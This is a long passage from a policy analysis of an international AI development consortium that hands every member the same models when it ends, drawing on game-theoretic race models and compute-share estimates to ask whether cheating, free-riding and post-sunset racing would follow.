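| The chance of surpassing rises to 15 percent | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Surpassing is worth 300 instead of 100 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| The programme costs 4 instead of 10 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Matching the models before the sunset is itself worth 20 | 11 | 10 | +1 |

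The caution that justifies having a consortium could also make it easier to surpass. A project that stops for months to test each model gives rivals time to catch up, especially those that skip the tests. Surpassing the consortium could be enormously valuable if a lead brought military dominance, as Goldstein and Salib fear, so even a very small chance of success might be worth the money. A spy who copied the consortium's algorithms would reduce the cost.

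The calculation also assumes that members are certain the endowment will arrive. If they doubt it, the secret programme regains some of its value as insurance. With the original numbers, cheating is worthwhile unless a member is at least 80 percent sure of receiving the models. If members were only 50 percent sure, the programme would still be worth 7.5 on average, a little over a third of its value with no promise.

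As in the five-year example, members could also withhold the endowment from anyone they caught running a secret programme. If the consortium detected one such programme in five and refused the cheater the models, which are worth 100, cheating would carry an expected penalty of 20 on top of the programme's cost of 10. With a 5 percent chance of success, a cheater would need surpassing the consortium to be worth at least 600 to break even.

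None of this gives members a reason to stop stockpiling chips, which would matter more if everyone had the same models. Kokotajlo worries about something similar in Plan A. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says that if the agreement collapsed after years of chip production, states would resume racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute. If the deal breaks down, he would like states to destroy the data centres built after it was made. A sunset would also release the accumulated compute, but on a known date, and members that had planned for it would be unlikely to agree to destroy their data centres.

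The endowment makes cheating pointless in the final year, but it does little to prevent a race after the sunset and could make open competition attractive. Once development is legal, a member no longer has to pay for secrecy or risk losing its copy, and it starts from the consortium's best work instead of trying to catch up with it. If getting ahead is worth 100, a programme costs 10, and these changes raise its chance of getting ahead from 5 percent to 30 percent, an expected loss of 5 before the sunset becomes an expected gain of 20 after it.

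### Whether members would still pay their share

An obvious objection is that if every member gets the same models whatever it contributes, each has a reason to contribute as little as possible.

Suppose a consortium has ten members, and each unit of money contributed makes the final models worth half a unit more to every member. If all ten contribute 10 units, each receives models worth 50 and is 40 better off. A member that pays nothing while the other nine pay receives models worth 45 and is 45 better off. Every member has the same incentive not to pay, but if none of them pays, there are no models. Free-riding would also reduce safety, because a secret programme could more easily overtake an underfunded consortium.

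Supporters of equal endowments can reply that only members that had paid their dues would receive one. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, but the consortium can still refuse to hand over a copy, just as a club can reserve its facilities for paying members. A member that withholds its 10 then gets nothing instead of 45, so paying becomes the better choice. The treaty could set dues by national income, so that a small country paid less than a large one and received the same files.

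Refusing the final models to a powerful member that had not paid would be as hard as refusing them to one that had cheated. A consortium could make the threat more believable by collecting dues every year and suspending late payers' access to any benefits members receive before the consortium ends. Members would find this smaller penalty easier to apply, and they would learn sooner whether it worked.

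A member's payments are also easier to check than its effort. A member could pay in full but send only its second-best researchers. Goldstein and Salib would have the joint laboratory attract the best researchers with the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources. That should work for scientists who are free to choose, but a government could refuse to let its top people leave.

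The leading members would still contribute far more than the rest, since they would bring the best algorithms and most of the chips. But giving every member the same models doesn't require treating them the same in everything else. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state sharing its leading models could charge a reasonable market price for access. A consortium could similarly pay its leading members for the technology they brought in, but it would have to do so before the sunset, while it still had profits to share.

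## Whether rivals who start level race less

After the consortium ends, every member would have the same models and the same freedom to build better ones. This equal start would calm the race that follows only if rivals who start level compete less hard than rivals who start far apart. Most economic theory predicts the opposite, because competitors tend to try hardest when the result is in doubt.

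Suppose two members compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total progress. If progress costs both the same, each does best by spending 25. If one has to pay four times as much as the other for the same progress, each spends only 16, and if it has to pay nine times as much, 9. The weaker member holds back because it will probably lose, and the stronger can then hold back too and still probably win. Giving both the same know-how moves them towards the first case, where together they spend half the value of the prize.

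In models of patent races, a large gap can discourage the firm that is behind, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In laboratory experiments on innovation, stiffer competition has led players who were level to invest more and, in some conditions, led those who were behind to invest less.

Heavy spending would be tolerable if members spent the money on careful work. But they could also save time by testing less, which is the danger a consortium exists to avoid.

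### Why a close race can be a careless one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The AI is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

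Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5.

1. If the runner-up lets the leader win at safety level s, it expects half of s, because it values a rival's safe AI at half as much as its own.
2. To win instead, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below s − 0.1, so it can expect no more than s − 0.1 from winning.
3. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − 0.1 is no more than half of s, which means that s is no more than 0.2. A leader that wants to keep its place therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

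In general, the leader's safety level is its margin divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same enmity, a margin of 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent, and a margin of 0.5 would remove it. If the teams are level, the margin and the safety level are both 0, however mild their enmity.

Knowing more about one's rivals also raises the risk in this model. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread at random between 0 and 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster if neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, and a 67 percent risk if each knows both. With five fully informed teams the risk is 83 percent, because the runner-up is usually closer behind the leader. If a consortium gave every member the same models, each would know that its rivals had them too, and there might be thirty members.

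The certain disaster at a tie comes from a strong assumption, which is that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. In their version, two states race and the one that is behind can still get lucky. They use a number called decisiveness for how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If the two states' capabilities are equal, their equations give a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster in a level race then depends on both numbers:

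| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 75% |

The right-hand column gives some support to equal endowments. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and at a decisiveness of 5, a fall in enmity from 0.9 to 0.4 would remove the danger completely. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because states are already hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a state's security. Sharing the consortium's final models might ease the hostility, but states would still have as much to fear from a rival building a much better successor first.

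Decisiveness would probably be high after the sunset. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. The successor to a model whose complete recipe every member holds would fit that description. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It spent heavily, and in 1945 it carried out the first test although some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Decisiveness would be lower, and a level start less dangerous, if nobody knew how to get from AGI to something far more capable.

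States that know one another's position can also avoid some mistakes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds within two years. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Members with identical models would at first avoid this kind of error, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information helps only when decisiveness is low enough. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread over a range of 1.44, the threshold is about 6. Above that, states take more risk when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because those that find they are close in capability cut safety sharply.

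The risk rises further if the loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster. After the sunset, every member with enough chips could train powerful systems, so an accident could come from a member with no chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the chance of disaster, and find that both states then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 0.9, making the risk depend equally on both states instead of only on the winner cuts the safety level by up to 45 percent.

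A consortium's end would also divide one project into many. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the total amount spent on speed and the danger from AGI. Past a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Governments may be more cautious than firms, or more frightened of one another, so the result applies to them only roughly.

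### What a lead is good for

A developer with a lead can use some of that time for safety work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that making algorithms and code public would bring competitors closer together and remove that slack. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI is working. A developer far enough ahead can wait six months, but one level with its rivals would lose the lead to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them would go ahead without the safeguard. Finke estimates the present American lead over China at seven months, which would be just enough to cover the six-month delay.

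The same applies to a safeguard that makes the AI worse at its job. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large lead could use the safe one until its engineers found a better method. A developer that did this in a close race could lose.

Bostrom also doubts that many holders of similar AI would keep one another safe. Systems built from the same template might all share the same flaw, and open development makes that more likely. With an equal endowment, every member would begin with identical copies, so any flaw would be shared at the start. Bostrom does see a political advantage in a closer race, because one small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Members worried about domination might accept some extra accident risk for that advantage.

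His argument is about continuous publication to the whole world, whereas an endowment is a single transfer to members. That transfer could remove the lead that let the consortium be careful and set members competing for a new one. Whoever found the first important improvement would have a reason to exploit it before the others caught up.

### When catching up makes a state more careful

The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Emery-Xu's can't wait for better knowledge. When waiting is possible, a level race can be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In every period, each state chooses whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Winning does a state no harm, losing does it some harm, and a disaster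 harms both states more than losing would.

In one worked case, a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys a version one step below its limit. A desperate state that is one step behind can win soon only by deploying its best version, at a risk of 11 percent. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent, so helping it catch up makes everyone safer.

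Starting level lowers the risk only if the state that is behind would otherwise have gambled on deploying its technology before it was safe. It gambles when enmity is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too weak to have a chance, it waits, and catching up then raises the risk by bringing it into the contest. Where enmity is very low, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe.

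The United States and China probably come closest to the dangerous case, with strong rivalry and a capable runner-up. For them, an endowment could remove the temptation to rush out a crude AGI to avoid falling behind. It would do less to stop them rushing its successor, which no member would yet understand. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think that two equally matched powers hold back partly because each hopes to be the first to have a technology that is both powerful and safe, and that this hope fades as the number of competitors grows. When they added a third state to their model, a three-way tie was still the safest arrangement when enmity was high, but they suspect that extra competitors would generally add to the danger. They also assume that rivals settle on the least risky stable outcome, which real governments might fail to do.

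In their model, sharing safety tools can also do harm. With a fairly low enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the state that is behind holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. A safety tool that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the total danger, because it would persuade cautious states to go ahead. This matters less between bitter rivals, who would take the risk anyway and would be safer with the tool. A consortium should perhaps share small safety improvements more cautiously than large ones, but this would be hard to reconcile with a promise to hand over everything.

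### A bargain that needs a gap

If equal rivals tend to compete, unequal ones might be able to strike a deal. In their working paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager explored whether the leader in a race could persuade the runner-up to drop out by sharing some of its knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs.

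Their model has two states. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, which they measure in units, and one state has a head start of at least one unit. In their main worked case, each period goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. Its research may also cause an accident, at an expected cost of 0.25 to each state.
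3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI, an advance so large that it ends the race.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead may give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes, or none.

Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period. If both states have it, they get 0.45 each, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets the full 0.9. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains 1 in every later period and the other loses 4. Each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, so winning is worth about 100 more than losing in total. Without a deal, both states do research until one of them wins.

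Under the deal, the runner-up does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so its lead never changes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, after 25 periods on average. The runner-up gains knowledge as fast as the leader without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents. If the leader keeps a discovery to itself, or the runner-up does any research, they return to racing permanently.

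The runner-up's threat to rejoin the race works because sharing keeps it close enough to do so. Payments of money can fail because they don't keep the runner-up close. As the leader drew further ahead, it would have less to fear and would eventually stop paying. The runner-up could foresee this and would start racing earlier, so the deal would unravel from the end, much as cooperation does in a consortium with a known last day.

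Whether both states keep the deal depends on the size of the head start:

| Leader's head start | Does the runner-up keep the deal? | Does the leader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 units | Yes | Yes | No race |
| 3 units or more | Yes | No | Race |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is two units ahead will share its knowledge if the runner-up agrees to stop racing, and the runner-up will accept. If the lead is only one unit, the runner-up has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its knowledge. High stakes make a deal more likely because the leader has more to fear from losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, no head start produced a deal.

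This is evidence against complete equalisation. If a state one unit behind would rather race, a state that is level has even less reason to drop out. The leader would also have no knowledge left to trade for the other's restraint. Stafford and Trager find this problem in a version of their model where the runner-up can't see the leader's discoveries and expects a transfer at fixed intervals. If the leader has a run of bad luck and the gap closes, it can't make the next transfer, and the deal collapses. Giving every member the same models and know-how would use up all the knowledge available for such transfers at once.

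The precise numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. In other cases Stafford and Trager examined, a deal was possible with a head start of only one unit, and they suspect this comes from counting knowledge in whole units. When the stakes are high and small advances are fairly valuable, they expect the runner-up to refuse a deal over a range of gaps close to zero.

A sunset also differs from their model in ways that limit what the model can prove about it. In the model, one state gives up the dangerous research for good, whereas after a sunset every member may do it. The model's two players never start level, so it doesn't directly test an equal endowment. It also assumes continuous sharing and that no one has yet won the prize. A consortium that ended after reaching AGI would hand its members much of the prize, and they would compete for whatever came next.

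The closest historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return the treaty guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it without that guarantee, then added it after other states objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within ten years. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them.

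Some studies, however, find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The nuclear powers also kept the bomb and shared a related, less dangerous technology, unlike a consortium that gives every member its most powerful models. A bargain closer to the treaty would give members the models for use in medicine, education and industry, but withhold the means of building a successor.

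### Equal strength and war

Rivals who start level might race hard and still not fight. The previous section's argument that parity removes the motive to attack a state that is pulling ahead has only partial support in the historical record. Statistical studies of past conflicts mostly find that two states of similar strength are more likely to fight each other than a strong state and a weak one are. This may be because a much weaker state usually gives way, while two equal states can each hope to win.

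These studies generally measure strength by armed forces, population, industry and the like. Identical AI models would leave most pairs of members as unequal as before on those measures, so the finding applies mainly to members that are already near equals, such as the United States and China. How states become equal may also matter. Many scholars who think parity is dangerous blame the period when a rising state catches up with a dominant one. An endowment could prevent such a period by stopping one member from surging ahead in AI, but it could also create one if AI made up for a small army and suddenly made a weaker member a match for its neighbour.

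The evidence on arms races is also mixed. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies found that wars tended to follow rapid arms build-ups, but a 1987 study found no extra risk from brief bursts of arming. A 1997 study found that most arms races went with a higher chance of conflict, except those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. If deterrence explains the nuclear exception, an AI race between nuclear powers might be less likely to end in war than other arms races, as long as AI didn't undermine the deterrent. None of these studies covers a technology that could disarm an opponent, and a state that expected such a technology might reason differently.

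### Limiting what members may train next

Supporters of equal sharing can reply that a level start is dangerous only if members are free to pull ahead. If the treaty ended the consortium's exclusive right but kept a limit on how capable any member's models could be, every member would start level and stay roughly level.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and spend about ten years using those systems to solve the remaining safety problems.

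In terms of the race models, a ceiling makes the contest much less decisive. A member that cut its testing to reach the ceiling a month early would gain little from the risk, because it would then have to wait for the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states choose full safety as decisiveness falls towards zero. A ceiling would also restore the option of pausing, which Bostrom feared openness would remove, because every member would pause together.

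But a ceiling needs inspections that continue after the consortium ends. The monitoring technology for Plan A's audits might take one or two years to develop. A consortium that already had such inspections could continue them after the sunset, but one that relied on being the only developer would have to build the system before it gave up its monopoly.

Plan A's ceiling is temporary as well. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to hurry. Agreements break down. New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project assumes that each side might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous models cheaper to train, until a few scattered computers were enough. A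 ceiling might therefore give members a decade or two before they again had to decide how to end it.

Equal models could also produce very unequal growth. If AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage over ten years. Plan A proposes confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. This is far more intrusive than a limit on training, and members that had just recovered their freedom to develop AI might resist it.

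Another approach is to keep sharing after the consortium ends. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, describes a consortium whose members regularly add their latest weights to a common pool. A member that breaks the rules loses access within 72 hours of a confirmed violation. Young offers a proof that under certain conditions members would keep cooperating because cheaters would lose later benefits, as they would in a consortium with no known last day.

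Sharing the models and know-how only once offers no such protection, because members who expect nothing more lose nothing if they are expelled. A promise to share later models too would give them a reason to avoid expulsion.

Young's theory is less rigorous than its mathematical form makes it look. The proof is only a sketch and relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, although audits in the model catch a cheat only 80 percent of the time. The design would also treat countries unequally. Full members would need perhaps a fifth of the compute of the leading laboratories and models that score at least 80 percent as well as the best, so most countries would get delayed access or observer status. An expelled member would keep every copy it had already received, so losing access to the next model would be a small punishment if that model were only slightly better than the last.

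## Whether states with more compute would pull ahead anyway

Even if members kept sharing their models after the consortium ended, they would not be equally powerful, because a model can do only as much work as its owner's chips allow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it had far more chips, and better ones. Members given the same models would be in a similar position on the day the consortium ended, with equal models but unequal chips.

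### What extra chips are good for

With extra chips, a country can run more copies of the model at once. In the earlier example, country B could run a thousand times as many copies as country A. Each copy can do a separate job, such as searching software for security holes, so B could get far more work done even though both countries have the same model. This is why Goldstein and Salib would have the United States and China split the compute for running their joint laboratory's models. They think a country with 1/10,000 of its rival's compute, and so 1/10,000 as many copies, would be little better off than one with no compute at all.

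A country can also use more compute on each task. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep whichever attempt passes a check. If the model solves a programming problem in 5 percent of attempts, a country that has enough compute for 10 attempts has a 40 percent chance of at least one success. With 30 attempts the chance is 79 percent, and with 150 it is almost 100 percent. If only one attempt in 200 succeeds, the chances fall to 5, 14 and 53 percent. So extra compute matters most on the hardest problems, which is probably where a scientific or military advantage would come from.

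Finally, countries need chips to build the next model. A country with more chips can run more experiments, training small models to test new methods, and then train a larger successor. These uses all compete for the same chips, so a government that used all its chips in the economy would have none left for research.

### Who has the chips

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. It cites Epoch AI, whose figures cover large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025.

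Those clusters are only a sample. The ones in Abecassis and colleagues' chart total about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many Nvidia H100s would match it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

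Newer estimates put China's share of compute lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one instead of five to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, or roughly a third of all China's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

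Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by electricity use, which puts China's share at about 11 percent, presumably because its chips do less work per watt. It projects that by 2031 China will have 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent, which would leave the United States with about 69 percent. For a treaty, the location of the chips probably matters more than who owns them, because a government can take control of a data centre on its own soil.

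National shares could change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At the present rate, 60 percent of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old. If a member stockpiled chips for five years before the sunset, most of its early purchases would hardly matter, and a member that could buy freely in the last two years could make up most of its shortfall.

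But China can't buy freely, and it can't yet make enough chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It expects Huawei to have an eleventh of Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028 and to get a ninth as much computing from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about a hundredfold.

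The largest buyers' spending on compute is also growing faster than the market. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### What five times the chips would buy

Suppose the United States, China and the EU, with compute shares of 75, 15 and 5 percent, all received the same models and devoted the same fraction of their chips to AI research.

1. Identical models need the same number of chips per copy. The United States could therefore run 5 times as many AI researchers as China and 15 times as many as the EU.
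2. Each additional researcher adds less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A simple way to allow for this is to let output grow with the square root of the number of copies, so that four times as many copies do twice as much.
3. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, and the square root of 15 is about 3.9. The United States would do research 2.2 times as fast as China and 3.9 times as fast as the EU.

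If nothing leaked between them, China would need a year to make the progress the United States made in its first five and a half months. China would then be about six and a half months behind.

The square root is only one possible assumption, so the table shows results for different powers of the number of copies. A power of 0.5 is the square root, and a power of 1 means that every extra copy counts in full.

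| Power | US output relative to China's | US output relative to the EU's | China's lag after a year | EU's lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 times | 15.0 times | 9.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 0.7 | 3.1 times | 6.7 times | 8.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 3.9 times | 6.6 months | 8.9 months |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 4.6 months | 6.7 months |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases the 0.7 on labour's share of research spending. That figure suits a case in which members have different numbers of AI researchers but the same equipment, while the 0.3 suits one in which they have the same number of researchers but different amounts of equipment. With Epoch's newer shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, the square root gives the United States 2.7 times China's output, and China falls seven and a half months behind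 in the first year.

These lags cover only research into better methods. The larger owner could also apply those methods in a training run five times the size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, China would need about 21 months of improvement in methods to make up for a training run five times smaller, and the EU about three years to make up for one fifteen times smaller.

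### How far compute limits AI research

A member short of chips can make up for them with talent if a good researcher can replace a hundred large experiments with a few small, well-chosen ones. But if nobody can trust an idea until it has passed a large experiment, that member's talented researchers will spend much of their time waiting.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. A value well above 1 means the firm can do so easily, and a value near 0 means it needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between compute and staff in AI research from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries.

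They got opposite answers from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers could easily replace each other. But experiments need more compute as the leading models grow. When they instead counted how many experiments near the frontier each company could run, the elasticity was about 0, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

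The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

This disagreement matters less than it might seem for a contest between members, because AI researchers are programs running on chips. A member with five times the chips can have five times the researchers and also run five times the experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, multiplying both inputs by five multiplies research effort by five under either estimate, reduced only by the penalty for working in parallel. The two estimates differ on whether a member with fewer chips could compensate with human talent. If 2.58 is right, it could, while humans still contribute much to the research.

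A rough guess by a researcher at METR (2026) supports something like the square root. The researcher thought AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research, because progress also depends on compute. This means research speed grows as researcher productivity to the power of about 0.55. But the guess assumes that compute stays the same while labour grows, so it probably understates the advantage of a member with more of both.

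Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They calculate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope exercise, that this would require each one-point rise in Epoch's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared and has been rising lately.

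Below that threshold, a member has to keep adding chips or people for its progress to keep speeding up. Above it, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, and a lead of a few months would mean a growing difference in what the models could do. If all members started with the same models, they would be about equally close to the threshold, but those running more copies would reach it sooner.

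*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which better technology speeds up research. It can make AI researchers cheaper to run, or it can let them do tasks that only humans could do before. If every member had the same models when the consortium ended, their AIs could all do the same tasks, but members with more compute could run more AI researchers. The analysis doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training, which would favour those members further.

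### How quickly followers catch up

China has tried to keep up with much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, so by this measure RAND's forecast was wrong. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Seven months is close to the lag in the square-root example after one year. But the example's lag keeps growing, to about 13 months after two years and 20 after three, while the real gap has not. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that it narrowed dramatically in 2025. The most likely explanation is that followers learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' outputs.

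Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a second measure of how fast others reproduce a leader's work. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, and by six to seven months in cyber skills such as hacking. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are.

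Abecassis and colleagues doubt that following will stay this cheap. Leaders can spend what they earn from their models on the next ones, while a country that uses older models is at a disadvantage throughout its economy. Security agencies may also stop companies from releasing the weights of their most capable models. Any of these would make recent lags a poor guide to how far behind followers would be if the leaders kept their work secret.

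Giving every member the same models and know-how would eliminate the lag on the day of the transfer. If members then shared as much as companies do now, China might be about seven months behind the leader again within a year or so, and members with fewer chips would be further behind. If members hid their work, the gap would probably keep growing. A seven-month lag would also matter more if AI were speeding up AI research, because the leader would make more progress in that time.

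### Cheaper for everyone, better for the largest owner

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why falling costs, the usual hope for small countries, spread each AI capability without closing the gap between countries. The cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

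Better chips and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more countries can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance. By the time a small country can afford a model that was once the best, the owner of the most compute has used the same improvements to build a better one.

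Suppose the United States has 15 units of compute, China 3 and the EU 1, in proportion to their shares. If a new capability takes 30 units to train today, and better methods cut that amount by a factor of 2.5 each year, the United States reaches it after about 9 months, China after 30 and the EU after 45. All three eventually get the capability, but they reach each later one in the same order.

Pilz and colleagues draw this conclusion for the case in which everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements. An endowment would create that condition at the sunset, so their result applies fairly directly. They add that the real world is less equal, because the largest investors also increase their spending fastest and discover methods they keep private. Shared know-how would remove the head start that private methods give, until members made new discoveries.

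The example puts China 21 months behind the United States, three times the lag Epoch measures. The measured lag may be smaller partly because American compute is divided among rival companies, so no single training run uses all of it. A government that combined its companies' chips after the sunset might be able to open a much larger gap.

Performance ceilings favour smaller members. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add almost nothing. Once a model can translate a letter or diagnose a common illness about as well as possible, every member with a copy can do it equally well. But success in contests such as financial trading depends on being better than the opponent, and Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage may bring a disproportionate reward. Cyberattack and defence probably work the same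 way. A small member could therefore have excellent public services and still be at a disadvantage in a conflict.

### Energy, factories and the pace of automation

Even with equal models and chips, members would differ in how much they could get out of them. Data centres need electricity, and a country that can't build power stations fast enough can't use all the chips it buys. This might eventually favour China. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, predicts that after 2030 the United States will run into power shortages that China won't face, and that China may by then have mastered the advanced lithography needed for the best chips, but it offers little evidence. It also says that Huawei's system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies use, and that those companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

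AI can design a machine, but factories still have to build it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible industrial explosion, in which a country's industrial output grows faster and faster. If AI-run factories could make the robots and chips for more AI-run factories, a country that started with a large manufacturing base would have an advantage that no model could supply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that compute is the American strength, while China relies on cheap, open models that many businesses adopt and improve. If China had the consortium's best models, it might therefore gain more from them in manufacturing than the United States would.

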